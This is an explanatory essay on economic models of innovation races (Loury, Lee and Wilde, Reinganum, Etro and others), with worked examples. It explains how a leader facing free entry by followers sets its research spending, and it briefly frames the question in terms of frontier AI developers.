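# How a leader in an innovation race behaves when followers can enter freely, and what this implies for frontier AI

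## What are a leader, a follower and free entry in an innovation race?

An innovation race is a contest in which several firms pay for research towards the same goal and the first to reach it gets most of the reward. Economists have built mathematical models of such races since the late 1970s, usually with patents in mind. The models also bear on whether a leading AI developer that rivals can cheaply copy will speed up and cut corners, or lose interest in running ahead.

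Copying here means that a rival obtains a capability for less than it cost to develop. Someone may steal a model or leak it. A developer may release an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Or a rival may use distillation, training its own model on the outputs of someone else's. Copying can make it cheaper to join the race and can also reduce what the winner earns, and these two effects may change a leader's behavior in opposite directions.

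"Speeding up" is also ambiguous. It can mean that the leader spends more than each rival, that it spends more than it did before entry became cheap, or that somebody succeeds sooner. Knowing whether the first is true doesn't settle the other two. A leader might outspend each rival and still spend no more than it did before, and the race can quicken without any change in the leader's behavior because more firms have joined.

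### The race as a model

In the standard model, each firm chooses its research spending, z. This spending determines the firm's arrival rate, h(z), which is its chance per unit of time of making the discovery. More spending raises the rate, though each extra unit usually adds less than the one before. The first firm to succeed takes a prize worth V and the others get nothing. The overall pace of the race, p, is the sum of all the firms' arrival rates.

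In *Patent Races and Market Structure* (Vickers, 1985), a firm's chance of winning is its own arrival rate divided by the pace p, which is the sum of all firms' arrival rates. The expected wait until one of them succeeds is 1/p. Suppose firm A has an arrival rate of 0.3 a year and firm B has a rate of 0.2. Then p is 0.5, so the expected wait is two years and A wins three times in five. If firm C joins with a rate of 0.1, the expected wait drops to one year and eight months. A's chance of winning falls to one half and B's to one third, even though neither has changed its own rate.

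A prize that arrives later is worth less today, so the models discount it at an interest rate r. A firm's expected winnings are then worth h(z)V / (r + p) in today's money. With a prize of 100 and an interest rate of 10 per cent, B's expected winnings are 20/0.6, or about 33, while A is its only rival. Once C has joined, they are 20/0.7, or about 29. Rivals affect B only through p, so one fast rival has the same effect on B as five slow ones if p is the same. Much of the later theory relies on this property.

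Patents are less essential to a patent race than the name suggests. Vickers classes such races as tournaments, which have a winner and losers, as distinct from research in which a firm's costs fall gradually as it does more research. Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues (1983), in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, accept that a patent does not generally stop imitation. In their account, the contest is a race because the payoff for coming first is much larger than the payoff for coming second.

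A more awkward assumption is that the race has no memory. A firm that has been at work for five years is no closer to the discovery than a firm that started this morning with the same arrival rate. Fudenberg and colleagues, like Vickers, object that a contest in which nobody can pull ahead is not really a race. Dropping the assumption changes the results. Fudenberg and colleagues let experience raise a firm's chance of discovery in a market where two firms could not both make a profit. An arbitrarily small head start then drove the second firm out if it had no way to leapfrog the first. *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter* (Gilbert, 2006) describes later simulations by Doraszelski in which the more experienced firm can instead reduce its effort and rely on what it already knows, while the other works harder to catch up. Economists have kept using the memoryless version largely because they can solve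 it, and Gilbert accepts that it may be a reasonable approximation in some industries.

### Who moves first, and who may enter

In the earliest of these models, all firms choose their spending at the same time, which is called Nash timing. In equilibrium, no firm could do better by changing its spending, given what the others spend. Under Stackelberg timing, one firm, the leader, commits to its spending first. The other firms, the followers, see that commitment and then decide whether to enter and how much to spend.

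"Leader" here means the firm that moves first, not the firm nearest to the discovery. In a race without memory, no firm is nearer than the others. In most of these models the leader also owns the best current technology and earns profits from it, but the first mover and the owner can be different firms. Etro (2004), in *Innovation by Leaders*, points out that if a newcomer moved first in his model with free entry, it would become the leader, and the owner of the current technology would do no research.

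Moving first helps a leader only if it cannot quietly change its decision afterwards. Economists call this commitment, and Etro's examples are investing in laboratories and equipment and hiring researchers. In a later and more general paper, *Stackelberg competition with endogenous entry* (2007), Etro concedes that a leader's commitment may not be credible in the long run. He relies on cases where the horizon is short or changing course is expensive, and he regards early investment in research as a solid example. Vickers had been more doubtful, concluding that no assumption about the order of moves is entirely satisfactory when firms must set their research effort once and for all at the start. This doubt matters here because the leader's influence over its rivals depends on their believing that it will keep to its budget.

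The number of followers may be fixed, perhaps because the law or a scarce input keeps other firms out. The leader then faces the same rivals whatever it does. Under free entry, which economists also call endogenous entry, followers keep entering until one more would expect no profit, so the model determines how many there are. Each firm pays a fixed entry cost, F, to take part, and this cost eventually stops new firms from entering.

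In the example above, suppose B spends 6 a year for as long as the race lasts. With A and C also in the race, B's prospects, net of that spending, are worth (20 − 6)/0.7 = 20. If the entry cost is 20, B just breaks even. A fourth firm like B would raise the overall pace to 0.8 and could expect only 14/0.9, a little under 16, so it would stay out. If the entry cost were 15 and the others kept spending as before, the fourth firm would enter.

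Etro's 2007 paper models a race with a leader and free entry in three steps. First, the leader enters and chooses its spending. Potential followers then see that choice and decide whether to pay the entry cost. Finally, those that enter choose their spending simultaneously. The leader can therefore influence both how many followers enter and how much each one spends. For convenience, Etro does not require the number of firms to be a whole number. In his 2004 paper, he describes this as a good approximation when entry costs are small and there are many firms, and warns that the analysis is more complicated otherwise.

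### Does a rival's effort spur a firm on or put it off?

A leader needs to know whether its followers will respond to its move by moving in the same direction or the opposite one. *Multimarket Oligopoly* (Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer, 1985) supplied the terms that economists use for this. If one of two petrol stations on opposite sides of a road cuts its price, the other will usually do best to cut too, so their prices are strategic complements. If one of two fishing boats selling in the same small harbour lands a bigger catch, the price of fish falls and the other has less reason to stay out late, so their catches are strategic substitutes.

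Research spending can be either. Which one it is depends on a choice that looks like bookkeeping, namely when the firm pays.

With a flow cost the firm pays z every year until somebody makes the discovery, much as it would pay a team of researchers. Its expected profit is

(h(z)V − z) / (r + p) − F.

With an up-front cost the firm pays the whole of z at the start, as it would for a laboratory, and its expected profit is

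h(z)V / (r + p) − z,

less any separate entry cost. The literature sometimes calls this second kind "contractual" cost.

Under flow costs, firm B's place in the race is worth 14/0.6, or about 23, before C arrives and 20 afterwards. Success today would bring B the prize of 100 but end the race, so B's gain from success is 100 minus the value of its place. C's arrival raises that gain from about 77 to 80, which gives B more reason to hurry, and B spends more. Research spending is therefore a strategic complement under flow costs.

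When firms pay for research up front, C's arrival has a different effect, because B no longer saves on research when another firm ends the race early. Raising B's arrival rate from 0.20 to 0.21 adds about 1.09 to its expected winnings before C joins and about 1.01 afterwards. The increase costs the same as before, so B buys less research, and spending is a strategic substitute. A dominant firm is an exception. In the up-front model in Loury's *Market Structure and Innovation* (1979), a firm responds to faster rivals by spending more if its own arrival rate exceeds the interest rate plus the combined arrival rates of all its rivals.

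Real research programmes have both kinds of cost. Vickers sketched a model in which laboratories are a sunk cost and researchers' wages are an ongoing one, and found that extra competitors could raise or lower a firm's spending. It would therefore be unwise to treat only one of the pure cases as realistic.

### Where the models came from

In Loury's 1979 model, identical firms choose simultaneously how much to invest and pay the cost up front. As more firms join, each one invests less, but the discovery comes sooner because the additional firms more than make up the difference. Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, and that research may then go faster than is best for society.

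Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation*, kept most of Loury's model but had firms pay a flow cost on top of a fixed entry cost. Two of Loury's four main conclusions depend on this difference, and one of them reverses, so that each firm invests more when it has more rivals. Vickers thought it somewhat misleading to call the two findings opposites, since Loury's concerns a lump sum and Lee and Wilde's concerns a yearly rate. A firm in Lee and Wilde's model can pay more each year and still pay less in total, because the race ends sooner.

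This work explained little about leaders because it treated all firms as alike. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery argued that a monopolist would outbid a newcomer for a patent, in a model where the highest spender wins for certain. In 1983, Jennifer Reinganum also set an incumbent with existing profits against a challenger, but made discovery uncertain. By Gilbert's later account, the incumbent in her model invests less than the challenger if the new product fully displaces the old one, because its new profits would partly replace its existing ones. *Innovation and Industry Evolution* (Reinganum, 1985) extended the analysis to many challengers and a sequence of innovations, with each incumbent holding a monopoly until a more inventive challenger replaces it.

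Reinganum's *Patent Races with a Sequence of Innovations*, the working-paper version of that article, says that interesting results in the field kept reversing under other, perhaps equally plausible, assumptions, so policy advice kept being revised.

Etro's 2004 paper produced another such reversal. In its model, the incumbent still has profits to lose, but it commits to its research spending first and followers can enter freely. The incumbent then spends more than each follower. The 2007 paper, published in a journal in 2008, extends the idea to markets where firms compete on price or quantity. Its patent race uses up-front costs, while the 2004 paper starts with flow costs and treats up-front costs as an extension, so a finding about how the leader's spending changes under one type of cost may not hold under the other.

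## Why might a leader hold back when the number of rivals is fixed?

A leader facing a fixed number of rivals may hold back because a new product would displace profits from the one it already sells. If it sets its budget before its rivals do, it may also hold back because a modest budget keeps theirs modest too. A leader can have either motive without the other, since an incumbent may choose its spending at the same time as its rivals, and a first mover may not have a product to sell yet.

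### Profits that the new product would displace

Suppose a firm's current product is worth 60 to it, and a better product that makes the current one obsolete would be worth 100. The firm would gain only 40 from discovering the better product, while an outsider would gain 100. Kenneth Arrow pointed out this difference in 1962. Economists call it the replacement effect because the incumbent's new profits partly replace its old ones. Gilbert stresses that Arrow's monopolist faced no competition in either the old technology or the new one, so it could delay the discovery without fear that someone else would make it.

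The effect is weaker if the old product keeps some of its value. A monopolist that sells both versions can charge keen customers more than reluctant ones, so it may earn more from the new product than a newcomer could. Moresi and Schwartz (2023) note in *Product Innovation with Vertical Differentiation* that a monopolist can also have the stronger incentive to innovate when the new product suits different tastes.

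Reinganum's 1983 model put the replacement effect into a race that chance decides. The equations in Etro's 2004 paper show how it works when all firms move together and pay flow costs. Each firm keeps adding to its research budget until

h′(z)(V − W) = 1.

Here h′(z) is the increase in the firm's arrival rate from one more unit of spending, and W is the value to the firm of being in the race before anyone succeeds. As in the example of firm B, the gain from success is the prize minus W. For a newcomer, W is only the value of the chance to win later, minus the cost of the research. For an incumbent, W also includes the profits that its current product will earn until somebody makes the discovery. The incumbent therefore gains less from success and spends less than a newcomer.

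In Reinganum's later model with many challengers, the challengers all invest at the same rate and the incumbent again invests less. Etro adds that an incumbent moving at the same time as its rivals will stop doing research altogether once it faces enough of them.

How much the incumbent has to lose can change over time. Parra (2019), in *Sequential innovation, patent policy, and the dynamics of the replacement effect*, models a leader whose patent will expire. As expiry approaches, the old profits are worth less and the leader does more research. Parra also finds that if the courts make a follower compensate the leader for the profits it destroys, the follower bears the replacement effect as well. If this protection is strong enough, Arrow's ranking reverses and followers invest less than the leader throughout the patent's life.

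### Why an incumbent might pre-empt its rivals instead

An incumbent's existing profits should not discourage it from innovating if it is bound to lose them anyway. This is true in Gilbert and Newbery's 1982 model because the highest spender is certain to get the patent.

Suppose now that the innovation is only partial, so the old product can still compete with the new one. If the incumbent wins the patent, it keeps its monopoly and earns 100. If a newcomer wins, the newcomer earns 45 and the incumbent earns 25 from the old product. Their total of 70 is less than 100 because competition lowers prices. The newcomer would pay up to 45 for the patent. The incumbent would pay up to 75, the difference between 100 and 25, so it can outspend the newcomer and keep it out of the market. The 60 that the incumbent earns today doesn't affect how much it would pay, because one of the two firms is certain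 to bring out the new product.

This advantage disappears if the innovation is drastic, meaning that the old product no longer limits what the winner can earn. Whichever firm wins then gets 100 and the other gets nothing, so both would pay the same for the patent.

The argument for pre-emption also assumes that firms cannot sell a patent once they have it, as Salant (1982) objected in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*. In the example above, a newcomer with the patent could earn 45 by using it or sell it to the incumbent for up to 75. Both firms would do better if whichever could do the research more cheaply did it and they then traded. Salant concludes that if such sales were possible, a newcomer with more efficient research would always win the race. Pre-emption also requires the incumbent to have a monopoly to protect. According to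 Gilbert, Vickers showed that when several firms already share a market, a newcomer has more reason than any of them to bid for a process that lowers costs slightly.

Whether an incumbent pre-empts or holds back depends on both how certain the outcome is and how large the innovation is. When the outcome is uncertain, the incumbent may keep earning its 60 for some time if nobody succeeds, and its own research would end that income sooner. If the innovation is also drastic, the incumbent has no monopoly premium to set against this loss, so it holds back, as in Reinganum's result. If the innovation is partial, either motive can prevail. Gilbert reports that it is easy to construct plausible numerical examples in which chance decides the race and the incumbent still invests at more than twice the newcomer's rate, provided the old technology remains a close substitute for the new one.

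Some evidence suggests that both motives operate. Schroth and Szalay (2007), in *Cash Breeds Success*, studied who won American drug patents between 1975 and 1999. Incumbents won more often when they were building on valuable patents less than two years old, and less often when the valuable patents were older. Schroth and Szalay infer that the replacement effect outweighs the motive to protect a monopoly after about two years. This evidence is indirect, because they observed who won each race but not each firm's spending on each project. It is also in slight tension with Parra's model, in which the replacement effect weakens as a patent ages, though two years is early in a patent's life. In the hard disk drive industry, incumbents innovated later than entrants despite a strong motive to pre-empt them. Igami attributes at least 51 per cent of this delay to the replacement effect.

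### How moving first changes the leader's choice

So far all the firms have chosen their spending together. In the 2004 paper, Etro lets the incumbent commit first while a fixed number of followers watch. Under flow costs, spending levels are strategic complements, so a faster leader makes its followers spend more. The leader has to allow for this. Its condition, after some rearrangement of Etro's equation, becomes

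h′(z)(V − W) = 1 + R × W,

where R is the increase in the followers' combined arrival rate when the leader spends one more unit. The additional term is a hidden cost. Each unit the leader spends provokes its followers, and faster followers are more likely to end the race before the leader can win it. If the leader also has a product on the market, they bring those profits to an end sooner as well. The leader therefore chooses a smaller budget than it would if everyone moved together. Its followers respond by spending less too, and the old product lasts longer. If its current profits are large enough, the leader may do no research at all.

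A small example shows the effect on its own, without any current profits. The figures are a calculation from Etro's equations and do not appear in the paper. Let the arrival rate be the square root of spending, the prize 10 and the interest rate zero, and let there be one follower. Both firms are already in the race, so the entry cost makes no difference. If the leader's arrival rate is y and the follower's is x, the follower spends x² and expects a profit of

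(10x − x²) / (x + y).

Its best response is x = √(y² + 10y) − y. When the firms move at the same time, both respond this way. Setting x equal to y gives each firm an arrival rate of 3.33 and spending of about 11.1.

A leader that moves first can work out the follower's response in advance. It knows that the overall pace will be √(y² + 10y), so its own expected profit is

(10y − y²) / √(y² + 10y).

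This is highest when y² + 15y = 50, which gives an arrival rate of about 2.81 and spending of about 7.9. The follower responds with an arrival rate of about 3.19 and spends about 10.2.

| | Spending per unit of time | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each firm, moving together | 11.1 | 50% | 3.33 |
| Leader, moving first | 7.9 | 47% | 3.37 |
| Follower, moving second | 10.2 | 53% | 3.62 |

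The overall pace falls from 6.67 to 6.00, so the expected wait for the discovery is about 11 per cent longer. Holding back lowers the leader's expected winnings by about 0.32 and its research costs by about 0.35, which leaves it only 1 per cent better off. The follower gains almost 9 per cent, though it did nothing to slow the race.

The leader's restraint also depends on its ability to commit to a budget. Once the follower had settled on a budget of 10.2, the leader would do better to raise its own to about 10.9. If the follower expected that increase, it would spend more than 10.2.

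Reinganum (1985) had already found this pattern in *A Two-Stage Model of Research and Development with Endogenous Second-Mover Advantages*. In this model, the firm that wins an initial research stage may move first in the development stage that follows. The first mover in development invests less and expects a lower payoff than each follower, and it is the least likely to get the patent. The model also includes a delay between the end of research and the start of development. But over both stages, the leader still expects more revenue than a follower.

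A leader can spend more when it has more rivals. With a second follower in the example, the three firms would spend 16 each if they all moved at the same time. If the leader moves first, it spends about 14.5 and each follower spends about 15.9. The leader still spends less than either follower, but nearly twice as much as it did with only one. Etro warns against generalizing from a case like this. Another rival gives every firm a direct reason to spend more, but it also changes how strongly the followers react to the leader, so the net effect can be more spending or less.

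### Why the timing of payment can reverse the result

The leader in this example holds back because the follower would match a higher budget. That response depends on flow costs, which firms pay for as long as the race continues. When firms instead pay for their research up front, spending is usually a strategic substitute, meaning that one firm spends less when the other spends more.

In Etro's model with up-front costs, as in Loury's, a follower cuts its spending in response to a faster leader whenever its own arrival rate is below the interest rate plus the combined arrival rate of its rivals. Evenly matched firms always meet this condition if the interest rate is positive. A leader with no current profits then has a reason to commit to more research than it would choose if all firms moved at the same time, because its followers will do less research in response.

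This effect is small when there is a single follower about as fast as the leader. The follower's arrival rate falls short of the threshold only by the interest rate, so the follower barely reacts to the leader. A follower much faster than the leader would still respond to a larger budget from the leader by spending more. An incumbent leader's old profits may also hold down its spending, even when its followers would respond to a larger budget by spending less. Up-front costs can therefore remove or reverse the strategic reason for holding back, but they don't ensure that the leader outspends its followers.

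### The general rule for strategic investment

The same reasoning applies well beyond research. Fudenberg and Tirole (1984), in *The Fat-Cat Effect, the Puppy-Dog Ploy, and the Lean and Hungry Look*, classified the investments firms might make to influence their rivals. Etro (2006), in *Aggressive leaders*, gives a compact restatement. An investment makes a firm "tough" if it leads the firm to compete harder afterwards, and "soft" if it leads the firm to compete less hard. Whether the firm should invest more or less to influence its rivals depends on how they respond.

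| | Rivals retreat from an aggressive leader (strategic substitutes) | Rivals match an aggressive leader (strategic complements) |
|---|---|---|
| Investment makes the leader tough | Invest more: "top dog" | Invest less: "puppy dog" |
| Investment makes the leader soft | Invest less: "lean and hungry look" | Invest more: "fat cat" |

Machinery that lowers production costs makes a firm a tougher competitor. If two firms compete by choosing how much to produce, the one with better machinery produces more and its rival usually cuts back, so the firm gains by buying more machinery than efficiency alone would justify. If they compete on price, the firm with better machinery has reason to charge less and its rival lowers its price in return, so the firm does better to buy less machinery than efficiency alone would justify. Advertising that wins loyal customers can make a firm less aggressive, because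 it has less reason to cut prices. If its rival raises prices too, the firm may gain by advertising heavily.

In a research race, a leader acts aggressively by spending more on research. A leader that spends little when research costs are paid over time is following a "puppy dog" strategy, holding back to avoid provoking its rivals. When costs are paid up front, a leader may instead spend heavily because evenly matched followers will respond by cutting their own investments, which is a "top dog" strategy.

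In *A Note on Fat Cats and Puppy Dogs*, von Ungern-Sternberg (1999) objects that the classification assumes the leader's investment has no direct effect on how a rival responds. This would be false, for example, if the rival could use the leader's research in its own work. Without that assumption, knowing whether the firms' choices are complements or substitutes is no longer enough to predict what the leader will do. Races in which the size of a lead matters also need a different analysis, because an experienced firm may discourage its rivals simply by being ahead.

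The leader's best choice may also change if the leader can affect how many rivals it has. Fudenberg and Tirole recognized that a leader might invest enough to keep a rival out when doing so is cheap. In the four cases in the table, however, the rivals stay in the market and only their behavior changes. Etro shows that once firms can enter freely, the leader no longer chooses the puppy dog or fat cat strategy and is always more aggressive than its followers.

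## Why does a leader outspend every follower when entry is free?

A leader facing a fixed set of rivals can slow the race by spending less. If anyone can enter, spending less only makes room for another follower, and the race runs just as fast. Etro showed in a 2004 paper that a leader facing free entry has no reason to keep its budget low and will spend more than any single follower.

### How free entry fixes the pace

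Take the race with flow costs again. A follower that has entered adds to its research budget until h′(z)(V − W) = 1, where W is the value of its place in the race before anyone succeeds. Followers keep entering until a place is worth exactly what it costs, so W equals the entry cost F. Each follower's spending therefore satisfies

h′(z)(V − F) = 1.

The leader's budget does not appear in this condition, so a follower that enters spends the same amount whatever the leader does.

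The same reasoning gives the overall pace. A follower's place is worth (h(z)V − z) / (r + p), and this must equal F, so

r + p = (h(z)V − z) / F.

The prize, the entry cost and the follower's spending determine everything on the right-hand side. The leader has no influence over p either.

Suppose we add an entry cost of 1 to the earlier example, in which the arrival rate is the square root of spending, the prize is 10 and the interest rate is zero. Each follower then has an arrival rate of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 and spends 20.25 per unit of time. The overall pace is 45 − 20.25 = 24.75. If all the firms moved at the same time, there would be 5.5 of them, allowing fractions of a firm for now. All the figures for this example are calculated from Etro's equations and do not appear in his papers.

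The leader can change how many followers enter. If it raises its own arrival rate by 4.5, one fewer follower enters, and the followers' combined arrival rate falls by 4.5. Economists call this one-for-one displacement, but it is one-for-one only in arrival rates, not in money or the number of firms.

This is consistent with the earlier finding that followers speed up when a leader does, because that finding holds when the number of followers is fixed. With free entry, a faster race is less profitable, so fewer followers enter, and Etro shows that the fall in their number more than offsets the extra effort. Once entry has adjusted, each remaining follower is back at 20.25.

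### The leader's best budget

The leader's expected profit from the race is (h(z)V − z) / (r + p) − F, like any other firm's. Since p will not move, the leader only has to make h(z)V − z as large as possible, which requires

h′(z)V = 1.

The leader's condition has V where a follower's has the smaller value V − F. Each extra unit of spending adds less to the arrival rate than the one before, so the leader must spend more than a follower to satisfy its condition. In the example, the leader chooses an arrival rate of 5 and spends 25, which is 23 per cent more than a follower spends. About 4.4 followers can then enter.

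A follower cannot reason in the same way because it sets its budget after the entry decisions. The number of rivals is fixed by then, so extra effort brings the end of the race closer and cuts short the follower's own place in it, which is worth F. The leader commits before anyone else enters, so when it adds effort, fewer followers enter and total effort stays the same.

Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin (2014), in *Aggregative Oligopoly Games with Entry*, compare leaders by how far the total of all firms' actions moves when the leader acts. For a research race, their comparison can be put into a single condition. Let s be the rise in the overall pace when a firm adds one unit to its own arrival rate. The firm's best budget then satisfies

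h′(z)(V − sW) = 1.

| Position of the firm | Value of s |
|---|---|
| Leader with a fixed number of followers, flow costs | Above 1 (about 1.3 in the earlier example with one follower) |
| Any firm choosing at the same time as its rivals | 1 |
| Leader with free entry | 0 |

A high s makes the firm cautious because its effort shortens a race in which its position is already valuable. Free entry removes that reason for caution.

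The leader's expected profit is very small. With a square-root arrival rate and no discounting, it is F³ / (V² − F²), or 1/99 in the example.

| | Spending per unit of time | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follower | 20.25 | 18.2% | 0 |
| Leader | 25 | 20.2% | 0.01 |

The gain is small because h(z)V − z is almost flat near its maximum. It equals 24.75 at a follower's budget and 25 at the leader's. If the leader's entry cost were 2 per cent higher than its followers', it would do better to stay out of the race. The theorem therefore determines how much a leader spends if it takes part, but the leader may gain little by taking part.

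### Why the replacement effect drops out

Suppose the leader also has a product that earns 20 per unit of time until somebody makes the discovery. With an overall pace of 24.75, those profits are worth 20/24.75, or about 0.81, in today's money. They are worth the same whether the leader spends 25 on research or nothing, because followers would make up the difference and keep the overall pace the same. The profits therefore don't affect how much the leader spends on research.

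The incumbent still gains less from the discovery than an outsider would, as Arrow said. But it cannot protect its old profits by holding back, because free entry keeps the expected wait for the discovery the same however much it spends. It can therefore ignore those profits when deciding how much to spend. Gilbert and Newbery's incumbent was in a similar position because somebody was certain to get the patent, whereas here chance still decides when the discovery comes.

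The incumbent outspends every follower only if it commits to its research budget first. If it chose its budget at the same time as everyone else, it would still do no research under free entry.

The result is stronger if the old product can still compete with the new one. In the earlier example of a partial innovation, a leader facing free entry behaves as if the prize were 75, the difference in its payoff between winning and losing the patent. A follower behaves as if the prize were 45 minus the entry cost. When Etro also lets firms choose how valuable an innovation to pursue, the leader aims for a more valuable one than its followers do, at least when entry costs are small.

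The leader also outspends each follower when firms pay their costs up front, even though spending is then usually a strategic substitute. With the same square-root arrival rate, prize and entry cost, each follower invests a lump sum of about 0.71 and the leader about 1.03.

Etro draws a paradoxical lesson for competition policy. A market where the same firm keeps innovating may be open to entry, while one where newcomers keep overtaking the incumbent may have hidden barriers. The example suggests applying this lesson cautiously, because its leader spends more than any follower and still loses four races in five. An outside observer would see frequent overtaking even though entry is free.

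### The result outside patent races

In *Aggressive leaders* (2006) and the 2007 paper, Etro extends the argument to any market where a firm's profit depends on its own action and its rivals' combined actions. "Aggressive" means doing more of whatever hurts rivals, such as producing more, charging less or spending more on research.

In the general proof, free entry means that each follower makes its best choice and just breaks even. These two conditions determine a follower's own action and the amount of competition it faces, whatever the leader does. If the leader were less aggressive than a follower, it would face more competition than a follower does, because its rivals would all be followers, while each follower's rivals would include the milder leader. A follower's best choice only breaks even against the lesser competition, so the leader would make a loss. If the leader matched the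 followers, it would break even, and it could do better by being slightly more aggressive.

This proof holds whether actions are complements or substitutes. When entry is free, the leader cares about how many rivals there will be, rather than how each one will react, as it would if their number were fixed.

The difference between a fixed number of rivals and free entry is sharpest when firms compete on price. With a fixed number of rivals, a price leader usually charges more than they do, to encourage them to keep their own prices high. It may earn less than they do, in which case no firm would want to go first. Under free entry, high prices would attract more firms, so the leader in Etro's model charges less than its followers and makes a profit while they break even.

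An aggressive leader need not invest more in everything. In Etro's 2006 paper, the leader invests first, and then all firms compete at the same time. If they compete on price, free entry makes the leader overinvest in cutting its costs, because lower costs let it charge less. It underinvests in quality, because a better product would give it a reason to charge more.

Free entry can also leave the leader with no followers at all. Etro's simplest case is a market for identical goods in which the margin over unit cost falls steadily as total output rises. Let the margin be 10 minus total output, and let entry cost 1. If nine firms chose their output at the same time, each would make one unit, the margin would be 1 and they would all break even. A leader facing a small fixed number of followers would make 5 units. Under free entry, followers enter or leave until the margin is 1, and it stays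 there as long as any of them remain. The leader therefore earns 1 on every extra unit and keeps expanding. Once it makes 8 units, no follower can profit by entering. The margin then rises to 2, and the leader earns 15 after paying its entry cost.

This is entry deterrence, and it happens here because the leader's unit cost never rises. In the research race, each extra unit of spending adds less speed than the last, so the leader stops increasing its spending well before it would drive every follower out. Etro notes that a leader may also deter entry in a race if the returns to research do not fall far enough.

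### Several leaders, and leadership that firms must buy

If several leaders commit to their budgets at the same time, before the followers enter, Etro finds that each one spends and earns exactly what a single leader would, provided that some followers still enter. An additional leader only reduces the room for followers. In the race example, four leaders with an arrival rate of 5 each would leave room for about one follower.

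Etro then asks what happens if any firm can buy the ability to commit, perhaps by building a laboratory early. All leaders earn the same profit while followers remain, so if leadership is cheap enough, firms keep buying it until there is little or no room for followers. If one more leader would lose money once the followers had gone, the market settles at the largest number of leaders that still leaves room for some followers. Otherwise, only leaders remain.

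In the example, a firm would pay at most 0.01 for leadership, or 1 per cent of the entry cost, as long as followers remained. It would therefore choose a more expensive way of committing only if that brought some other benefit, such as lower costs. Etro finds that a leader with lower production costs is still aggressive, whether the firms compete on price or quantity.

### Would the leader keep to its budget?

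In the race with flow costs, followers have reason to doubt that the leader will keep spending heavily. Once 4.4 followers have entered, the leader's spending no longer affects their number, so the leader would do better to cut its budget from 25 to about 20.2. If potential followers expected this cut, more of them would enter and the leader's advantage would disappear. An incumbent with a profitable product would want to cut even further.

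Under free entry, the leader is tempted to lower its budget later, whereas with a fixed number of followers it was tempted to raise it. Spending that the leader cannot recover is therefore very useful under free entry, because the leader cannot later cut it.

Etro replies that early investment in research is a solid commitment. This argument is strongest for up-front costs, which the firm cannot change later. A finished laboratory fits this description well, but researchers' salaries fit it less well, since a firm can stop hiring or move people to other work. The theorem is therefore more secure for research spending that a firm sinks at the start than for spending it renews each year.

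Etro also has to explain why the incumbent moves first. He argues that its last discovery probably gave it a head start in the next race, and that even a small technological advantage could let it commit early. This is plausible, but it is an assumption about the industry, not a result of the model. Free entry makes the first mover aggressive, whether or not it is the incumbent.

### What if the number of firms must be whole?

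Etro credits the economist David de Meza with pointing out a difficulty that arises because the number of followers must be a whole number. When the entry cost and the incumbent's current profits are high enough, Etro could not rule out special cases in which the leader spends less than its followers.

The example is such a case, even if the leader has no current profits. If the leader spends between about 5.1 and 45.6, exactly four followers enter. Because the number of rivals is fixed within that range, the leader again has a reason to hold back. Its best budget is about 19.2, while each follower spends about 19.7. It could keep the fourth follower out by spending 45.6, but its expected profit would fall from 0.111 to 0.103.

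A small change reverses that choice. If the leader's existing product earned 5 per unit of time, the leader would do better to keep the fourth follower out, and would then spend more than twice as much as each of the other three. The overall pace would no longer be independent of the leader. It would be about 22.2 with four followers and 19.9 with three, compared with 24.75 when fractions of a firm are possible.

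Etro's approximation is meant for races with many firms. In the 2007 paper, he says his analysis covers two extremes, a market with one potential follower that the leader may shut out and a market with a leader and many small followers. The example has four or five firms, which puts it between these extremes, so the theorem does not predict its exact outcome well.

Anderson and colleagues bound the error for actions that are strategic substitutes. In that case, the total of all firms' actions falls short of its free-entry level by at most one follower's contribution. They find the error harder to bound for strategic complements, which include research spending under flow costs, because a single missing firm can change the total a lot.

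Another way around the problem is to assume that the followers are tiny. *Aggregative Games and Oligopoly Theory* (Anderson, Erkal and Piccinin, 2019) models a few large firms alongside a continuous mass of very small ones, and finds that free entry still holds the total constant. This assumption keeps the pace fixed but weakens the comparison between leader and follower. A tiny follower ignores its own effect on the pace, just as the leader does, so it has no reason to hold back either. A leader outspends a follower with the same costs and prospects only because the follower is large enough to affect how soon the race ends.

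### What if the followers are not alike?

So far all the followers have paid the same entry cost. Suppose instead that some pay less, perhaps because they already own equipment or employ the right people. When the leader spends more, the followers with the highest entry costs drop out first. Those that remain can break even in a faster race, so the pace no longer returns to its old level. Anderson and colleagues show that when an established firm becomes more aggressive, the total of all firms' actions rises and fewer firms are active. If actions are complements, each remaining firm also does more.

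The leader's extra effort now speeds up the race somewhat, so s is above zero and part of the replacement effect returns. The condition h′(z)(V − sW) = 1 implies that the leader outspends its followers only if s times the value of its own position is less than the value of a follower's place. Suppose a follower's place is worth 1 and the leader's position is worth 5, mostly because of its existing product. The leader will then spend less than a follower if more than a fifth of its extra effort adds to the overall pace.

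In an appendix to the 2007 paper, Etro reaches a compatible result for followers that differ in profitability. The leader becomes more aggressive if actions are substitutes and less aggressive if they are complements, in which case it may even do less than its followers. Potential entrants in most industries probably differ, so it seems wise to treat the perfectly fixed pace as a limiting case. A profitable incumbent can disregard its current profits only when conditions are close to that limit.

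But the pace of the race is hard to change when the followers at the margin are alike. Anderson and colleagues consider a subsidy that goes to some firms but not to the marginal entrants. The subsidised firms do more research and the race speeds up for a while, but then fewer firms take part and the overall pace returns to where it was. Agreements between some of the firms to cooperate on research also leave the pace unchanged.

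### Does having a leader improve the outcome?

Etro claims that having a leader improves welfare. Free entry can bring too many firms into a race, since each pays an entry cost to pursue a prize that only one can win. A leader takes the place of some of these firms. In the 2007 paper's patent race, the discovery arrives as soon as it would without a leader, and the followers break even in either case, so welfare rises by the amount of the leader's profit.

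In the race example, the leader's presence reduces total entry costs by about 0.11 and raises expected research costs by about 0.10. The difference is the leader's profit of 0.01, or a thousandth of the prize. A benefit this small would not justify much effort to create a leader.

Customers may lose when the leader drives everyone else out. In the example with identical goods, total output falls from 9 units to 8 and the margin doubles. Customers lose 8.5 and the leader gains 15, so total surplus rises. With few firms, even total surplus may fall. In a preliminary draft, *Leadership, Horizontal Integration, Bundling, and Market Performance in Price-Setting Markets*, Martin and Vandekerckhove (2011) study a price leader facing a small whole number of rivals. Where leadership left that number unchanged, prices rose and both customers and society as a whole did worse.

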